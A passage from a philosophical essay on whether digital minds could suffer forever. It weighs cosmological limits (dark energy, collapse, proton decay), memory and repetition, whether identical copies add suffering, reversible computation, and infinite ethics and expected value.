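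But the formula is only a convenient summary of past observations, and it soon gives strange results for the future. By the time distances had quadrupled, w would be about 1.8. An ordinary field can have w above 1 only if some of its energy is negative, in which case the universe might collapse.

### A collapse in 20 billion years

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) works out a future of this kind. In its model, dark energy consists of a negative cosmological constant and an axion field, a hypothetical field associated with an extremely light particle. The field behaves like a ball on a hill. While the universe expanded quickly, the expansion held the ball in place, and the field's energy stayed constant. The expansion is now slower, and the ball has started to roll down.

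If the total energy density of the universe today is 1, the best fit gives 0.28 to matter, 2.33 to the axion field and −1.61 to the cosmological constant. Expansion dilutes the matter, and also the axion field once that starts rolling, but not the negative constant. The expansion stops when the positive and negative parts cancel. In the best fit, this happens about 11 billion years from now, when distances are 1.69 times what they are today. The universe then shrinks, and it collapses completely about 20 billion years from now.

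Such a collapse would limit how long one mind could last far more than proton decay would. At a speed-up of 10^8, a mind would live through 2 × 10^18 subjective years in 20 billion external years. That is about 150 million times the present age of the universe, but only 2 × 10^-24 of the 10^42 subjective years it could live through if protons last 10^34 years.

Energy would not be a problem. At 10^15 bit erasures per subjective second, the mind would need about 300 watts at room temperature, which over 20 billion years adds up to less than a third of the world's energy supply in 2025. Heat from the collapse would shorten the run only slightly, because the background radiation would reach room temperature when the universe had shrunk to about a hundredth of its present size, which in this model happens within the last 1% of the remaining time. Unlike in Tipler's Omega Point, the mind couldn't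 fit endless thoughts into the final moments, because light would have time to cross only a finite distance.

The collapse would limit total suffering much less than it would limit the suffering of one mind. The Sun's lifetime energy output is enough for 10^42 subjective years, which a controller could divide among 5 × 10^23 minds running in parallel until the collapse.

Luu and colleagues got their figure of 20 billion years by starting from the 4.2σ result and using the Dark Energy Survey's supernova data from before the recalibration. They assumed a single axion field with a fixed energy scale and a w that never goes below −1. The data leave the size of the negative constant very uncertain. Using average values from all the fits instead of the best fit puts the collapse about 26 billion years from now. The data also allow a constant of zero, which would prevent the collapse. If the constant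 is positive, the data don't require an axion field.

In 2002, long before the recent hints, *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* found a similar collapse within 10 to 20 billion years in many axion models. The short lifespan therefore comes partly from the kind of model used. Lahav and Shah consider two other ways the universe could collapse and say that the data favour neither.

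### Why past measurements can't settle the far future

Even a 5σ detection would show only that dark energy has changed up to now. If a field causes the change, its future behavior depends on its potential energy at values the field hasn't reached yet.

*The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (García-García, Ferreira and Wolf, 2026) shows that we can observe only a small part of the hill, meaning the field's potential energy. In the models it examines, the field has moved only about a tenth of the natural unit for such fields over all of cosmic history. Over such a short stretch, many hills are almost indistinguishable from a simple curve with the same height, slope and curvature.

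For example, suppose the field's energy falls as e^(−x), where x is how far it has rolled. Near x = 0, this is almost the same as 1 − x + x²/2. At x = 0.1 the two differ by less than 0.02%. But the first curve falls towards zero forever, while the second reaches a minimum of one half at x = 1. A field that followed the first curve could keep losing energy forever, and hibernation might work. A field that followed the second would settle at half its original energy and then act as a cosmological constant, which would make subjective time finite.

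The field's energy could also mask a very small constant. *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe*, a 2003 paper, takes a model in which dark energy thins out forever and adds a negative constant whose size is 1/N² of today's energy density, where N is a large number. The model still fits the observations. But its total energy density falls as one over the square of time, so when the universe is roughly N times its present age, the negative constant cancels the remaining energy density and the universe begins to collapse.

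To rule out such a collapse for the next 10^34 years, astronomers would have to measure today's energy density to about one part in 10^47. They currently know w0 to within about 0.05.

A hidden positive constant would matter just as much. If it were a millionth of today's dark energy density, the minimum temperature would be a thousandth of the present estimate, and Gurses' limit on the number of erasures would be a million times higher. Both limits would still rule out endless suffering for a mind whose thinking produces entropy. No measurement can distinguish a constant of exactly zero from one that is small enough, so observations alone could never show that endless thought was possible. A well-tested theory might give a reason to expect exactly zero, but physicists don't have such a theory.

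Growth in the density of dark energy is equally hard to rule out. By the formula Freese and Kinney used for the expansion rate, the rate would become infinite in about 100 billion years if w stayed at −1.1. Cosmologists call this a Big Rip, because it would pull apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. If w stayed at −1.01, which current measurements still allow, the Big Rip would come in about a trillion years.

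The table gives the limit for each future. It assumes a speed-up of 10^8 and thinking that always produces some entropy.

| What dark energy does | What happens to the universe | Longest run for one mind if protons last 10^34 years | Could the run be endless if matter never decays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present density | Expands forever, with a minimum temperature of about 10^-30 kelvin | 10^42 subjective years | No |
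| Thins out, then levels off above zero | Expands forever, with a lower minimum temperature | 10^42 subjective years | No |
| Thins out towards zero forever | Expands forever and keeps cooling | 10^42 subjective years | Perhaps, if someone could build a machine that kept growing and always woke up |
| Becomes negative, as in Luu and colleagues' best fit | Collapses in about 20 billion years | 2 × 10^18 subjective years | No |
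| Grows, with w fixed at −1.1 | Tears itself apart in about 100 billion years | 10^19 subjective years | No |

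## Would an endless run contain new suffering or the same suffering again?

A mind with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states. Even if dark energy thins out forever and somebody builds a machine that never fails, an endless run would eventually return the mind to states it had already been in. How much it suffered would then depend partly on whether an exact repeat of a pain counts as more pain.

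### Why a finite memory must repeat itself

Suppose a mind and its virtual surroundings run as a single program in which each state determines the next. A program with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. With three bits there are eight, so the ninth state in any run must match an earlier one. Whatever followed that state the first time follows it again, and the program repeats the same loop forever.

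Varied input from outside could prevent an exact loop. The digits of pi use only ten symbols but never settle into a repeating pattern, and a mind could likewise pass through old states in new orders. But an hour of its life has a fixed number of steps, each ending in one of a finite number of states, so only finitely many different hours are possible. In an endless run, at least one of them would have to occur infinitely often.

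Analogue memory would not change this unless the machine kept growing. Garriga and colleagues derive a limit on the information any container can hold by imagining that it collapses into a black hole. Entropy can't fall in the collapse, so the container can't have held more information than the black hole's entropy allows. That entropy is proportional to the black hole's surface area. A sphere ten centimetres across could hold at most about 4 × 10^67 bits.

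### Why 400 bits are enough to avoid repetition

Krauss and Starkman's energy limit allows 1.35 × 10^120 erasures, or about 2^399. If each step erases a bit, a mind with more than about 400 bits of memory has more possible states than it could ever visit. Gurses' looser limit of 5 × 10^122 erasures raises the memory threshold only to 408 bits.

Four hundred bits is 50 bytes, enough for a short sentence. Garriga and colleagues estimate that a typical book contains 10^7 bits and the human genome 10^10. A human-like mind of 8,000 terabytes has about 6 × 10^16 bits, and the number of its possible states has about 19 million billion digits.

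Reversible hardware could take more steps for each erasure, but this hardly matters, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A machine that took 2 × 10^13 times as many steps would need only 44 more bits to avoid repeating a state. Nearly all possible states would be noise rather than a mind in pain. But even if only one state in 10^(10^15) involved suffering, the number of such states would still have more than 18 million billion digits.

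A human-sized mind with finite resources would never be forced to repeat itself, but its pains might still become monotonous. If it could tell apart a trillion different one-second pains, feeling each one once would take about 32,000 subjective years. After that, only its memories and surroundings could make another second of pain new.

A mind could avoid exact repetition forever if its memory kept growing, even very slowly. The memory needed for a counter that numbers every step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is how fast Dyson's analogue memory would grow. But a counter that the mind never reads wouldn't change what the mind feels.

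### Does an exact repeat add suffering?

A controller could also choose repetition at any time, for example by running one minute of pain a trillion times and resetting the mind to its starting state after each run. If every run counts, the mind would suffer for 1.9 million subjective years. At a speed-up of 10^8, the runs would take about a week, and a perfectly efficient computer at room temperature would need only 48 kilowatt-hours.

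Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a thesis he calls Duplication. The alternative, which he calls Unification, is that there is only one experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, so nobody could object to the copying on that ground. Bostrom finds this implausible, and more so if the universe is infinite, because chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and under Unification nothing we did could add any pain.

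Bostrom's other argument is that Unification would make measurements much weaker evidence about the world. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers get 3.1 kelvin by mistake, but they are very rare. Under Unification, each possible experience exists exactly once however many observers have it, so the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones.

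He also applies Unification to experiences at different times, which is what matters for a loop. Under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 this evening, when it entered a state no brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a state another brain had been in millions of years ago. Similarly, the mind in the loop would produce pain during its first minute and no new pain in any later one, even though it would behave the same way each time.

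Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends the opposing view. He imagines your brain and an exact duplicate at opposite ends of a table, with a scientist feeding both the same signals. The scientist swaps matching quarters of the two brains, one pair at a time, and you seem to stay where you are after each swap. After four swaps, all the matter has changed ends and you haven't moved. Yet if the scientist had moved each whole brain to the other end, we would say that you had moved, even though the result would look exactly the same. Zuboff concludes that there was only ever one experience, which both brains were having.

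Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A second copy of *Huckleberry Finn* doesn't create a second Huck, and he thinks an experience is likewise the same one whenever it occurs. A trillion runs of the same minute would then be copies of a single minute of experience. Zuboff still thinks other people's pain matters. In his view, all conscious beings are the same person, so everyone has a selfish reason to care about all of them.

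Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout the swap, whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter. This seems right, because the puzzle is about which stream is yours, not how many there are. The comparison with a novel also assumes what Zuboff needs to show. Instances of pain could count separately, like copies of a novel, just as a doctor ordering painkillers counts patients rather than kinds of pain.

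### Some tests of the view that repeats add nothing

Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case that seems to favour Unification. Our world turns out to be one of 100 identical simulations, and the organisation running them is short of money. It can either shut down 99 of them or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100, with a 99% chance of losing them all. On average, one simulation survives either way, but Wei Dai prefers the option that guarantees a survivor and takes this preference as a sign that extra copies add little. Wei Dai leaves open how to reconcile this with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare.

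The preference could come from wanting humanity to survive, but a version about pain removes that motive. Suppose 100 identical minds are in agony, and we can either end the agony of 99 for certain or take a gamble with a 99% chance of ending it for all of them and a 1% chance of ending it for none. If copies add no suffering, the certain option is worthless, because one mind in agony is as bad as 100. But it is hard to believe that rescuing 99 minds achieves nothing.

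A commenter on Wei Dai's post thinks that 50 copies of a tortured mind are no worse than one, except to the extent that they contain different information. But a controller could make each run different by adding a row of 40 black or white dots at the edge of the victim's vision. The dots can form about 1.1 trillion patterns, enough to make that many one-minute runs unique. If exact repeats add nothing but near-repeats count in full, the dots would raise the total from one minute of suffering to about 2 million years. If near-repeats also count for less, the dots would no longer cause this increase, but then two people with very similar toothaches would matter less than two people with different ones.

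*On building Omelas for shrimp* considers what follows if only distinct lives matter. Assuming 10,000 distinct kinds of shrimp mind and a million possible environments, there are only 10 billion distinct shrimp lives, and any further shrimp would be duplicates that add no moral value. By the same reasoning, a mind with finite memory could suffer only a finite amount, even in an endless run. But while variety may well be part of what makes a life good, monotony doesn't make pain any less bad.

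Someone might compromise and say that each repeat counts for less than the one before. The table shows the total for the one-minute loop.

| How much each run counts | A trillion runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | 1.9 million years | Infinite |
| The nth run counts 1/n as much as the first | 28 minutes | Infinite |
| Half as much as the run before | Just under 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
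| Only the first counts | 1 minute | 1 minute |

Any such discount is hard to justify to the victim. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About* proposes that two versions of a mind deserve equal weight if neither can tell from the inside which one it is. The victim in the last run can't tell that it isn't in the first, so the test gives both runs equal weight. Its author later called the test slightly inadequate because it is unclear which physical processes count as versions of you. That is less of a problem when the same machine runs the same program again.

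### Counting the runs

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another reason to disregard copies. Under what it calls the Ignore-Copies view, the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, so it can't matter.

Bostrom's case of the insulator in a computer's wires shows why counting experiences is difficult. He thinks one mind becomes two when the halves of the computer can no longer affect each other. If the insulator only sometimes blocks the signals, he accepts that there could be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 1.78 identical pains. A computer with unreliable parts that happened to run a mind correctly might likewise produce 0.85 of a pain. The pain would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

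Runs that follow one another are easier to count than copies that overlap, because a clock can show when each one starts and ends. Counting becomes harder if the controller interleaves the runs, doing one step of each in turn. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that chips running language models already mix the computations for many conversations. He argues that if such computations were conscious, there could be many minds or at most one, and that it isn't clear how to decide. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that counting basic computations avoids the question of how many individuals there are. By that measure, a trillion runs involve a trillion times as much computation as one.

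The controller might also record the mind's states during the first run and copy them back into memory, in order, a trillion times. Reducing Suffering's essay argues that a machine that looks up stored answers isn't conscious, because consciousness depends on going through the process that produces them. If so, replaying the recording would add no suffering, and the controller would have to recompute every minute to cause more.

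Bostrom's arguments are more convincing than Zuboff's, and the tests above also support counting each repeat as additional suffering. If repeats count, an endless loop would contain endless suffering, although the victim would never experience more than a minute of it at a time.

### Does suffering matter less if the mind forgets it?

A mind that lived for 10^42 subjective years could remember almost none of them. If it spread 8,000 terabytes of memory evenly over its life, it would have one bit for every 1.6 × 10^25 years, about 10^15 times the present age of the universe. It could still know how old it was, because counting to 10^42 takes only 140 bits. But the controller could write the same number into a mind started a minute ago, and that mind would believe it was just as old.

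Forgetting a pain doesn't undo it. A patient who was in agony during an operation still suffered, even if a drug later erased the memory.

Forgetting does remove suffering that depends on memory, such as despair at how long the pain has already lasted. But it can also remove relief, because a mind that the controller resets every minute can't get used to a pain or learn to cope with it, as people sometimes do. The controller could even choose a starting state with memories of a million years of torment, so that every minute would seem to come after all of it.

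### Would it still be the same person?

Freese and Kinney think that finite memory makes every individual mortal. They add that while the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the matter needed to build more memory is out of reach beyond the horizon. Their conclusion depends on how much memory a person needs to keep to survive.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose life she no longer remembers. If a digital mind kept 99.99% of its direct links from each year to the next, it would have 37% of the original links after 10,000 years and about one in 22,000 after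 100,000 years. It would still be continuous with the original mind but barely connected to it.

If psychological continuity is enough to make someone the same person over time, one person could suffer for all 10^42 years. If identity also requires direct connections, such as memories, the run contains a long series of people who gradually turn into one another. The total suffering is the same, but no single person suffers for nearly that long, because forgetting eventually ends the first victim's existence, as death would end a human being's.

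That might be little comfort to the first victim. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed that if someone says you will be tortured tomorrow, you aren't reassured to hear that you will lose all your memories first. Many people would still fear the pain as their own. Parfit thought that what matters in survival can come in degrees, which would allow the victim to worry less about pain in the very distant future.

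A controller who wanted one particular person to suffer for the whole time would therefore have to choose between letting the mind form new memories, which would slowly turn it into someone else, and repeatedly resetting it, which would keep it the same person but never let it get beyond the first minute or day. The controller could vary the torment each day, but the victim would still wake every morning with the same memories of an ordinary life and no trace of the day before. By Parfit's standard, this looks more like a great many one-day lives with the same childhood than one very long life.

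### Running a mind backwards

A reversible computer can clear its memory by retracing its steps, so it could run a loop while losing very little energy. The controller would run the mind forwards through a minute of pain and then backwards to where it started. The machine would erase nothing, so it would lose energy only through friction and errors. Krauss and Starkman wouldn't call this kind of existence life, but the mind might still feel pain.

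In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what a simulated brain would experience if it were run forward and then backward to its starting state. During the backward half, it might have the same thoughts and feelings a second time, or have them in some different, reversed form. Or, since the two halves together change nothing, perhaps there was never any experience at all.

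*Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum* (2010) describes a similar case, in which an electron triggers a computer if it takes one of two possible paths. The computer simulates human thinking, then runs in reverse until no trace is left. The paper suggests that if the first half of the run counts as an observer, the second half could count as a time-reversed observer. Each cycle of the loop would then contain two minutes of pain. The mind couldn't notice the reversal, because its memory at each point on the way back would be the same as at that point on the way out.

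*The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026) raises the question of who had the experience if a reversal leaves no physical evidence of it. Such reversals might have happened to us many times without affecting who we are now. The paper takes no position on whether a reversible process can be conscious, but it considers erasing a conscious being's experience a deep ethical problem. If the forward half of the process hurts, reversing it seems to destroy the evidence of the pain without preventing it.

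### Does consciousness need irreversible steps?

Aaronson suggests that a mind may have to do something irreversible to be conscious. It would have to keep amplifying microscopic events into lasting records, as a brain does when tiny differences inside its cells affect what it does next. This involves decoherence, in which information about a quantum system leaks into its surroundings and can't be recovered. On this view, a simulation that someone could perfectly reverse would never have been conscious, because it would not have leaked any information. He adds that it is hard to say what "killing" or torturing such a system would mean, since someone could always reverse the killing or "untorture" the system.

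He presented the talk as entertainment and says he has no convincing argument for the idea from first principles. Its appeal is that it would solve several puzzles at once, for instance by ruling out conscious Boltzmann brains.

The idea also implies, oddly, that whether a mind is suffering now could depend on whether its records ever come back together. Aaronson accepts that we might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain. In a sealed universe, everything might eventually reverse, and then nobody would ever have been conscious. He responds that in our universe light carries the records away towards the event horizon, so nobody can ever recover them. He says that if dark energy turned out to behave differently, we should give up his proposal rather than conclude that we were never conscious.

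*Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?* (2007) gives a reason to doubt the link between thinking and irreversibility. It shows that any computation in our universe could have an equivalent in a universe where entropy falls. So if our sense of time must point in the direction of rising entropy, it can't depend on computation alone. Anyone who believes that running the right program is enough for experience, as most of the calculations here assume, therefore has reason to reject Aaronson's condition.

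Aaronson's full proposal would rule out consciousness in more than just reversible machines. He thinks a conscious system might be impossible to copy exactly, because its behaviour would depend on microscopic details that nobody could measure without destroying them. Ordinary computers are designed so that such details don't affect what they do. If consciousness requires these details, a digital mind that a controller can back up, copy or reset exactly can't suffer at all.

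Suppose instead that only irreversibility is necessary for consciousness and that digital minds can have it. A loop that erased nothing would then be painless, and every second of suffering would use up some free energy. In a universe with a cosmological constant, even a mind that only repeated itself could suffer only for a finite time. How long would depend on how much irreversibility consciousness needs. If each conscious moment must generate as much entropy as Dyson estimated for a living person, about 10^23 bits, Krauss and Starkman's budget would last for 4 × 10^89 subjective years instead of 4 × 10^97.

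If Aaronson is wrong and reversible minds can suffer, each second of pain requires no fixed minimum of energy. A perfect loop, running forwards and backwards without friction or errors, could continue forever even under a cosmological constant. But in a real machine, heat at the de Sitter temperature would occasionally flip a bit, and the controller would have to use free energy to correct it or let the errors build up until the program stopped running a mind.

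## Does it matter whether suffering is endless or only astronomically long?

A mind sped up by a factor of 10^8 that ran for as long as protons last would suffer for about 10^42 subjective years. In a few speculative futures, it might suffer without end. The victim would find it almost impossible to tell which was happening, but the difference affects whether we can compare the suffering with anything else and how seriously we should take unlikely ideas in physics.

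### What goes wrong with infinite totals

Suppose one victim suffers for 10^42 years and another for twice as long. The second suffers more, and freeing either of them a year early reduces the total by a year. Now suppose both suffer forever, but one is always in twice as much pain. Both totals are infinite, and in ordinary arithmetic with infinities they are equal. Giving either victim a century without pain would leave the total unchanged.

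Bostrom (2011) shows in *Infinite Ethics* that this problem could affect every choice anyone makes. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, as he thinks modern cosmology suggests, it contains infinite amounts of both good and bad. We can add or remove only a finite amount, which changes neither total. Under a theory on which we should make the total as good as possible, causing a famine would then be no worse than ending one.

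Comparing lives day by day settles the simplest cases. If one immortal victim's daily pain is 2, 2, 2, 2, ... and another's is 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., the first is worse off every day and therefore worse off overall. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan extended this idea to cases where neither victim is worse off every day. If the second victim's pain is instead 1, 3, 1, 1, ..., the second victim is worse off on the second day, but the first still suffers more in total over any three or more days.

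Other cases remain unclear. A mind might have one unit of pleasure on the first day, two units of pain on the second, and one unit of pleasure on the third, then repeat this cycle forever. Its running total goes 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and never settles on one value, so it is hard to say whether this life is better or worse than feeling nothing. If the life ended on a particular day, we could judge it by its total on that day.

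In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that even if the universe is infinite, many theories let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed, provided that part is finite. But switching off a mind that would otherwise suffer forever would have an infinite effect. They say that improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite effects still raise serious unsolved problems. Suffering that lasts 10^42 years doesn't raise these problems, because we can add it to other harms and compare it with them.

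### Would 10^40 years be a fairer punishment than eternity?

Philosophers of religion have long discussed endless suffering because many Christians and Muslims have believed that God punishes some people with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* describes the common objection that a just God would not impose an infinite punishment for finite crimes. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Hell and Universalism* (2019) points out that people can sin for little more than a hundred years. *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of* says that even Hitler did only a finite amount of evil.

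Defenders of eternal punishment reply that a crime is more serious if its victim has a higher status, that God's status is infinite, and that every sin wrongs God, so every sin is infinitely serious. But then all sins would seem to deserve the same punishment, although most people think that planning a murder is worse than killing in a rage. The reply also doesn't justify a controller in tormenting a digital mind, which may have done nothing wrong.

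The objection applies almost as strongly to a punishment of 10^40 years as to an endless one. If someone had tortured every person who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, for 80 years each, the total would be about 10^13 years of torture. A sentence of 10^40 years would be 10^27 times as long. It could be proportionate only for someone who had already caused suffering on a similar scale, as a cruel controller might.

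The same objection applies to much shorter hells. 1000-Word Philosophy mentions a belief that a sentence in Naraka, a Sanskrit name for hell, can last millions of years. That is tens of thousands of times as long as the life it punishes.

Cain (2002), in *On the problem of hell*, suggests that a punishment could be endless without being infinite. His example is a traveller with a headache who flies away from the Earth ever closer to the speed of light, so that each Earth day feels half as long as the one before. By Earth clocks the headache never ends, but the traveller experiences only a finite amount of it, like the digital mind that keeps halving its speed. If such a punishment is less unjust than an ordinary eternity in hell, the reason must be that it contains less suffering, since by Earth clocks neither ends.

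### Could the victim tell the difference?

Suppose a controller runs two identical minds in the same way but will release one after 10^42 subjective years and never release the other. Until that release, they have the same experiences. However old the second mind becomes, its past suffering is finite, and only its future suffering is infinite.

A victim's beliefs about the future can make the present worse. Augustine thought the damned would despair because they would know escape was impossible. But a controller can choose what to tell a digital mind. The mind would despair just as much if the controller lied that its suffering was endless, and a mind whose suffering was endless might be hopeful if the controller promised every night to release it the next morning.

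Even a true promise of release would be little comfort if the release were 10^42 years away. After a trillion years, the victim would have suffered through only 10^-30 of that time. If we compressed the whole period into an 80-year film, a human lifetime would last about 2 × 10^-31 seconds.

This is a good reason to think that endless suffering need not feel different from astronomically long suffering, but it doesn't show that the two are equally bad. A patient in the first hour of an operation without anaesthetic may be unable to tell whether it will last two hours or ten, but ten hours would still be worse.

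### Death and physics compared as limits

Death and proton decay would both make suffering finite, but anyone comforted that death ends suffering should find almost no comfort in the limits that physics sets. In external time, 10^34 years is about 10^32 times as long as an 80-year life, and the corresponding 10^42 subjective years are about 10^40 times as long. Even in the model where the universe collapses in 20 billion years, a mind at the same speed-up could suffer for 2 × 10^18 subjective years, or 25 million billion human lifetimes.

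Death also ends human suffering early and with certainty. People usually die within a century, so even the most determined torturer has little time. Nobody knows how to keep a human body alive indefinitely, and the torturer will die too. By contrast, the claim that physics must eventually stop a digital mind depends on how dark energy behaves and on whether consciousness needs irreversible steps.

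People can also sometimes choose death. A dying patient can refuse treatment, and in some countries a doctor may legally end the life of a patient whose suffering is unbearable. If a digital mind managed to delete itself, the controller might restore it from a backup.

Philosophers have asked whether a loving God would likewise refuse to let the damned stop existing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two reasons God might refuse. The first is that existence is good in itself, though the encyclopedia answers that people who speak of "a fate worse than death" seem to think suffering can outweigh that good. The second is the hope that the damned will repent. Hope could be a reason not to delete a suffering digital mind if rescuers were likely to free it soon, but it is a poor reason if the controller will never relent and no rescue is possible.

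### Does each added year count as much as the last?

So far, we have assumed that a year of suffering is equally bad whenever it occurs in a life. The table shows how much this assumption matters by totaling suffering of constant intensity, with the first year's suffering as the unit.

| How much the nth year counts | 80 years | 10^42 years | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | 80 | 10^42 | Infinite |
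| 1/n as much as the first | 5 | 97 | Infinite |
| Half as much as the year before | Just under 2 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| n times as much as the first | 3,240 | 5 × 10^83 | Infinite |

If the nth year counts 1/n as much as the first, 10^42 years of agony is only about 20 times as bad as 80 years. If each year counts half as much as the one before, endless agony is hardly worse than 80 years of it. But then the last 79 of those 80 years together count for less than the first, which is very hard to accept.

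Endless pain can add up to a finite total if it fades quickly enough. Cain gives the example of a headache that is half as intense each day as on the day before, so the whole headache is only twice as bad as its first day. In the table, every year hurts equally, so a year could count for less only because of when it falls in the victim's life.

Discounting the future has the same effect. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, endless suffering counts as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's objection that nobody would think it right to care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance. Parfit thought that discounting for distance in time was no more justified.

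Suffering might instead grow worse the longer it goes on without a break. Exhaustion and despair can build up, and a victim may lose every source of comfort. However, a mind with finite memory has only finitely many possible states, so there is a limit to how intense its suffering can get. Once it reaches that limit, further years can't feel any worse. Anyone who thinks each further year still counts for more than the last must hold that a long history of suffering makes the present worse even if the victim can't feel the difference.

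These views also differ on which is worse, one mind suffering for 80 million years or a million minds suffering for 80 years each. If every year counts equally, the two are equally bad. If the nth year counts 1/n as much as the first, the million shorter lives are about 260,000 times as bad as the single long one. If the nth year counts n times as much as the first, the single long life is about a million times as bad as the shorter ones combined.

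Giving every moment equal weight seems the most plausible view for suffering of constant intensity. Two minds in the same state of agony seem equally badly off at that moment, even if one has just started running and the other is 10^20 years old. We may find this hard to accept because we have little feel for large numbers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) notes in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and that a billion years of torture seems hardly worse to us than a million. The same weakness may explain why 10^42 years of suffering and an eternity of it seem about equally bad.

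### Could mild discomfort become worse than torture?

If each added year of pain matters as much as the one before, a very long mild pain might be worse than a short agony. Bentham's Bulldog argues for this by comparing a series of pains, each only slightly different from the last. Sitting in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit would be torture. If the water were a hundredth of a degree cooler but the pain lasted 100,000 times as long, that would surely be worse. Repeating this step eventually leads to water that is only mildly uncomfortable. If each step makes things worse, mild discomfort that lasts long enough must be worse than the original torture.

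One commenter thinks this treats suffering too much like a quantity that adds up. A trillion radio waves can't knock an electron out of an atom the way one gamma ray can, and agony may similarly be a different kind of state from discomfort. That would be a reason to reject at least one of the steps, but not to think that the later years of an agony count for less than the earlier ones.

For a single mind, a physical limit could make part of the dispute irrelevant. Cooling the water from 200 to 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps. If one year of torture grows 100,000 times longer at each step, the final discomfort must last 10^45,000 years, far more than the 10^42 available. An endless run would be long enough. A run of 10^42 years would also be long enough if lengthening the pain by only 1% were enough to make each step worse, because the final discomfort would then last about 10^39 years.

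### How a small doubt makes expected suffering infinite

We don't know for certain that endless computation is impossible. A standard way to take uncertainty into account is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value. Suppose a controller will run a mind for as long as physics allows. There is a probability p that this means forever, and otherwise it means 10^42 subjective years. The expected suffering is

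p × ∞ + (1 − p) × 10^42 = ∞.

Expected suffering is infinite if there is any nonzero probability p that the suffering never ends, whether p is one in ten or one in 10^100. No observation could justify setting p to exactly zero. Reducing p a thousandfold would surely be an improvement, but expected suffering would still be infinite.

An expected value can also be infinite when every possible outcome is finite. Suppose that dark energy thins out and then levels off at some fraction x of its present density. Gurses' limit on total thinking, about 2 × 10^100 subjective years at today's density, then becomes 2 × 10^100 / x. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected limit is

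2 × 10^100 × ∫ dx/x, from x = 0 to x = 1,

which is infinite. Values of x between 0.1 and 1 contribute about 5 × 10^100 years. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute the same amount, because they are a tenth as likely but allow ten times as much thinking. So does each smaller range, without end. Yet x has zero probability of being exactly 0, so the real limit would almost certainly be finite.

The result holds unless very small values of x are much less likely than larger ones. It doesn't require all values to be equally likely, which nobody has a good reason to think. But it concerns only the maximum suffering that physics allows. Expected suffering would be infinite only if the chance of somebody inflicting that maximum didn't shrink too quickly as the maximum grew.

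Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why such cases are troubling with the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so it seems better than any prize it could give. If the units are years of suffering, the gamble is worse than any of its possible results. A victim facing it should then be relieved to learn how long they will suffer, however long that is.

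### Accepting that tiny chances can decide everything

One response is to rank options by expected value, however small the probabilities. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* starts from an example based on Freeman Dyson's hibernation proposal. A donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives run on computers in the far future. By expected value, the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. By the same reasoning, it would be better to let someone die for a one in 10^100 chance of preventing endless torment.

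Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

These mistakes are a reason to distrust our first reaction, but the conclusion has implications that are hard to accept. Bostrom considers a rule that puts the chance of infinite good or bad ahead of everything finite. This rule would permit a disaster that destroyed a million species like ours if it made infinite good even 0.00000000000001% more likely. Bostrom doubts that we can avoid this result by assuming that far-fetched possibilities on each side cancel out, because it would be almost miraculous if they did so exactly.

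The rule would also be hard to apply to endless computation, because the same hardware could support endless happiness. If both have a nonzero probability, the expected total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The essay *On infinite ethics* says that being willing to act on tiny chances of infinite value doesn't help much, because the hard part is deciding which infinite outcomes are better. A commenter on the essay objects that the value at stake in decisions is finite and that the subject has little bearing on real choices, but this would solve the problem only for someone who gave infinite value zero probability.

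### Putting a limit on how bad things can be

Expected suffering stays finite if there is a limit to how bad any amount of suffering can be. For example, suppose the badness of T years is

T / (T + 10^10),

so that it gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. A million years then has a badness of about 0.0001, a trillion years about 0.99, and endless suffering 1.

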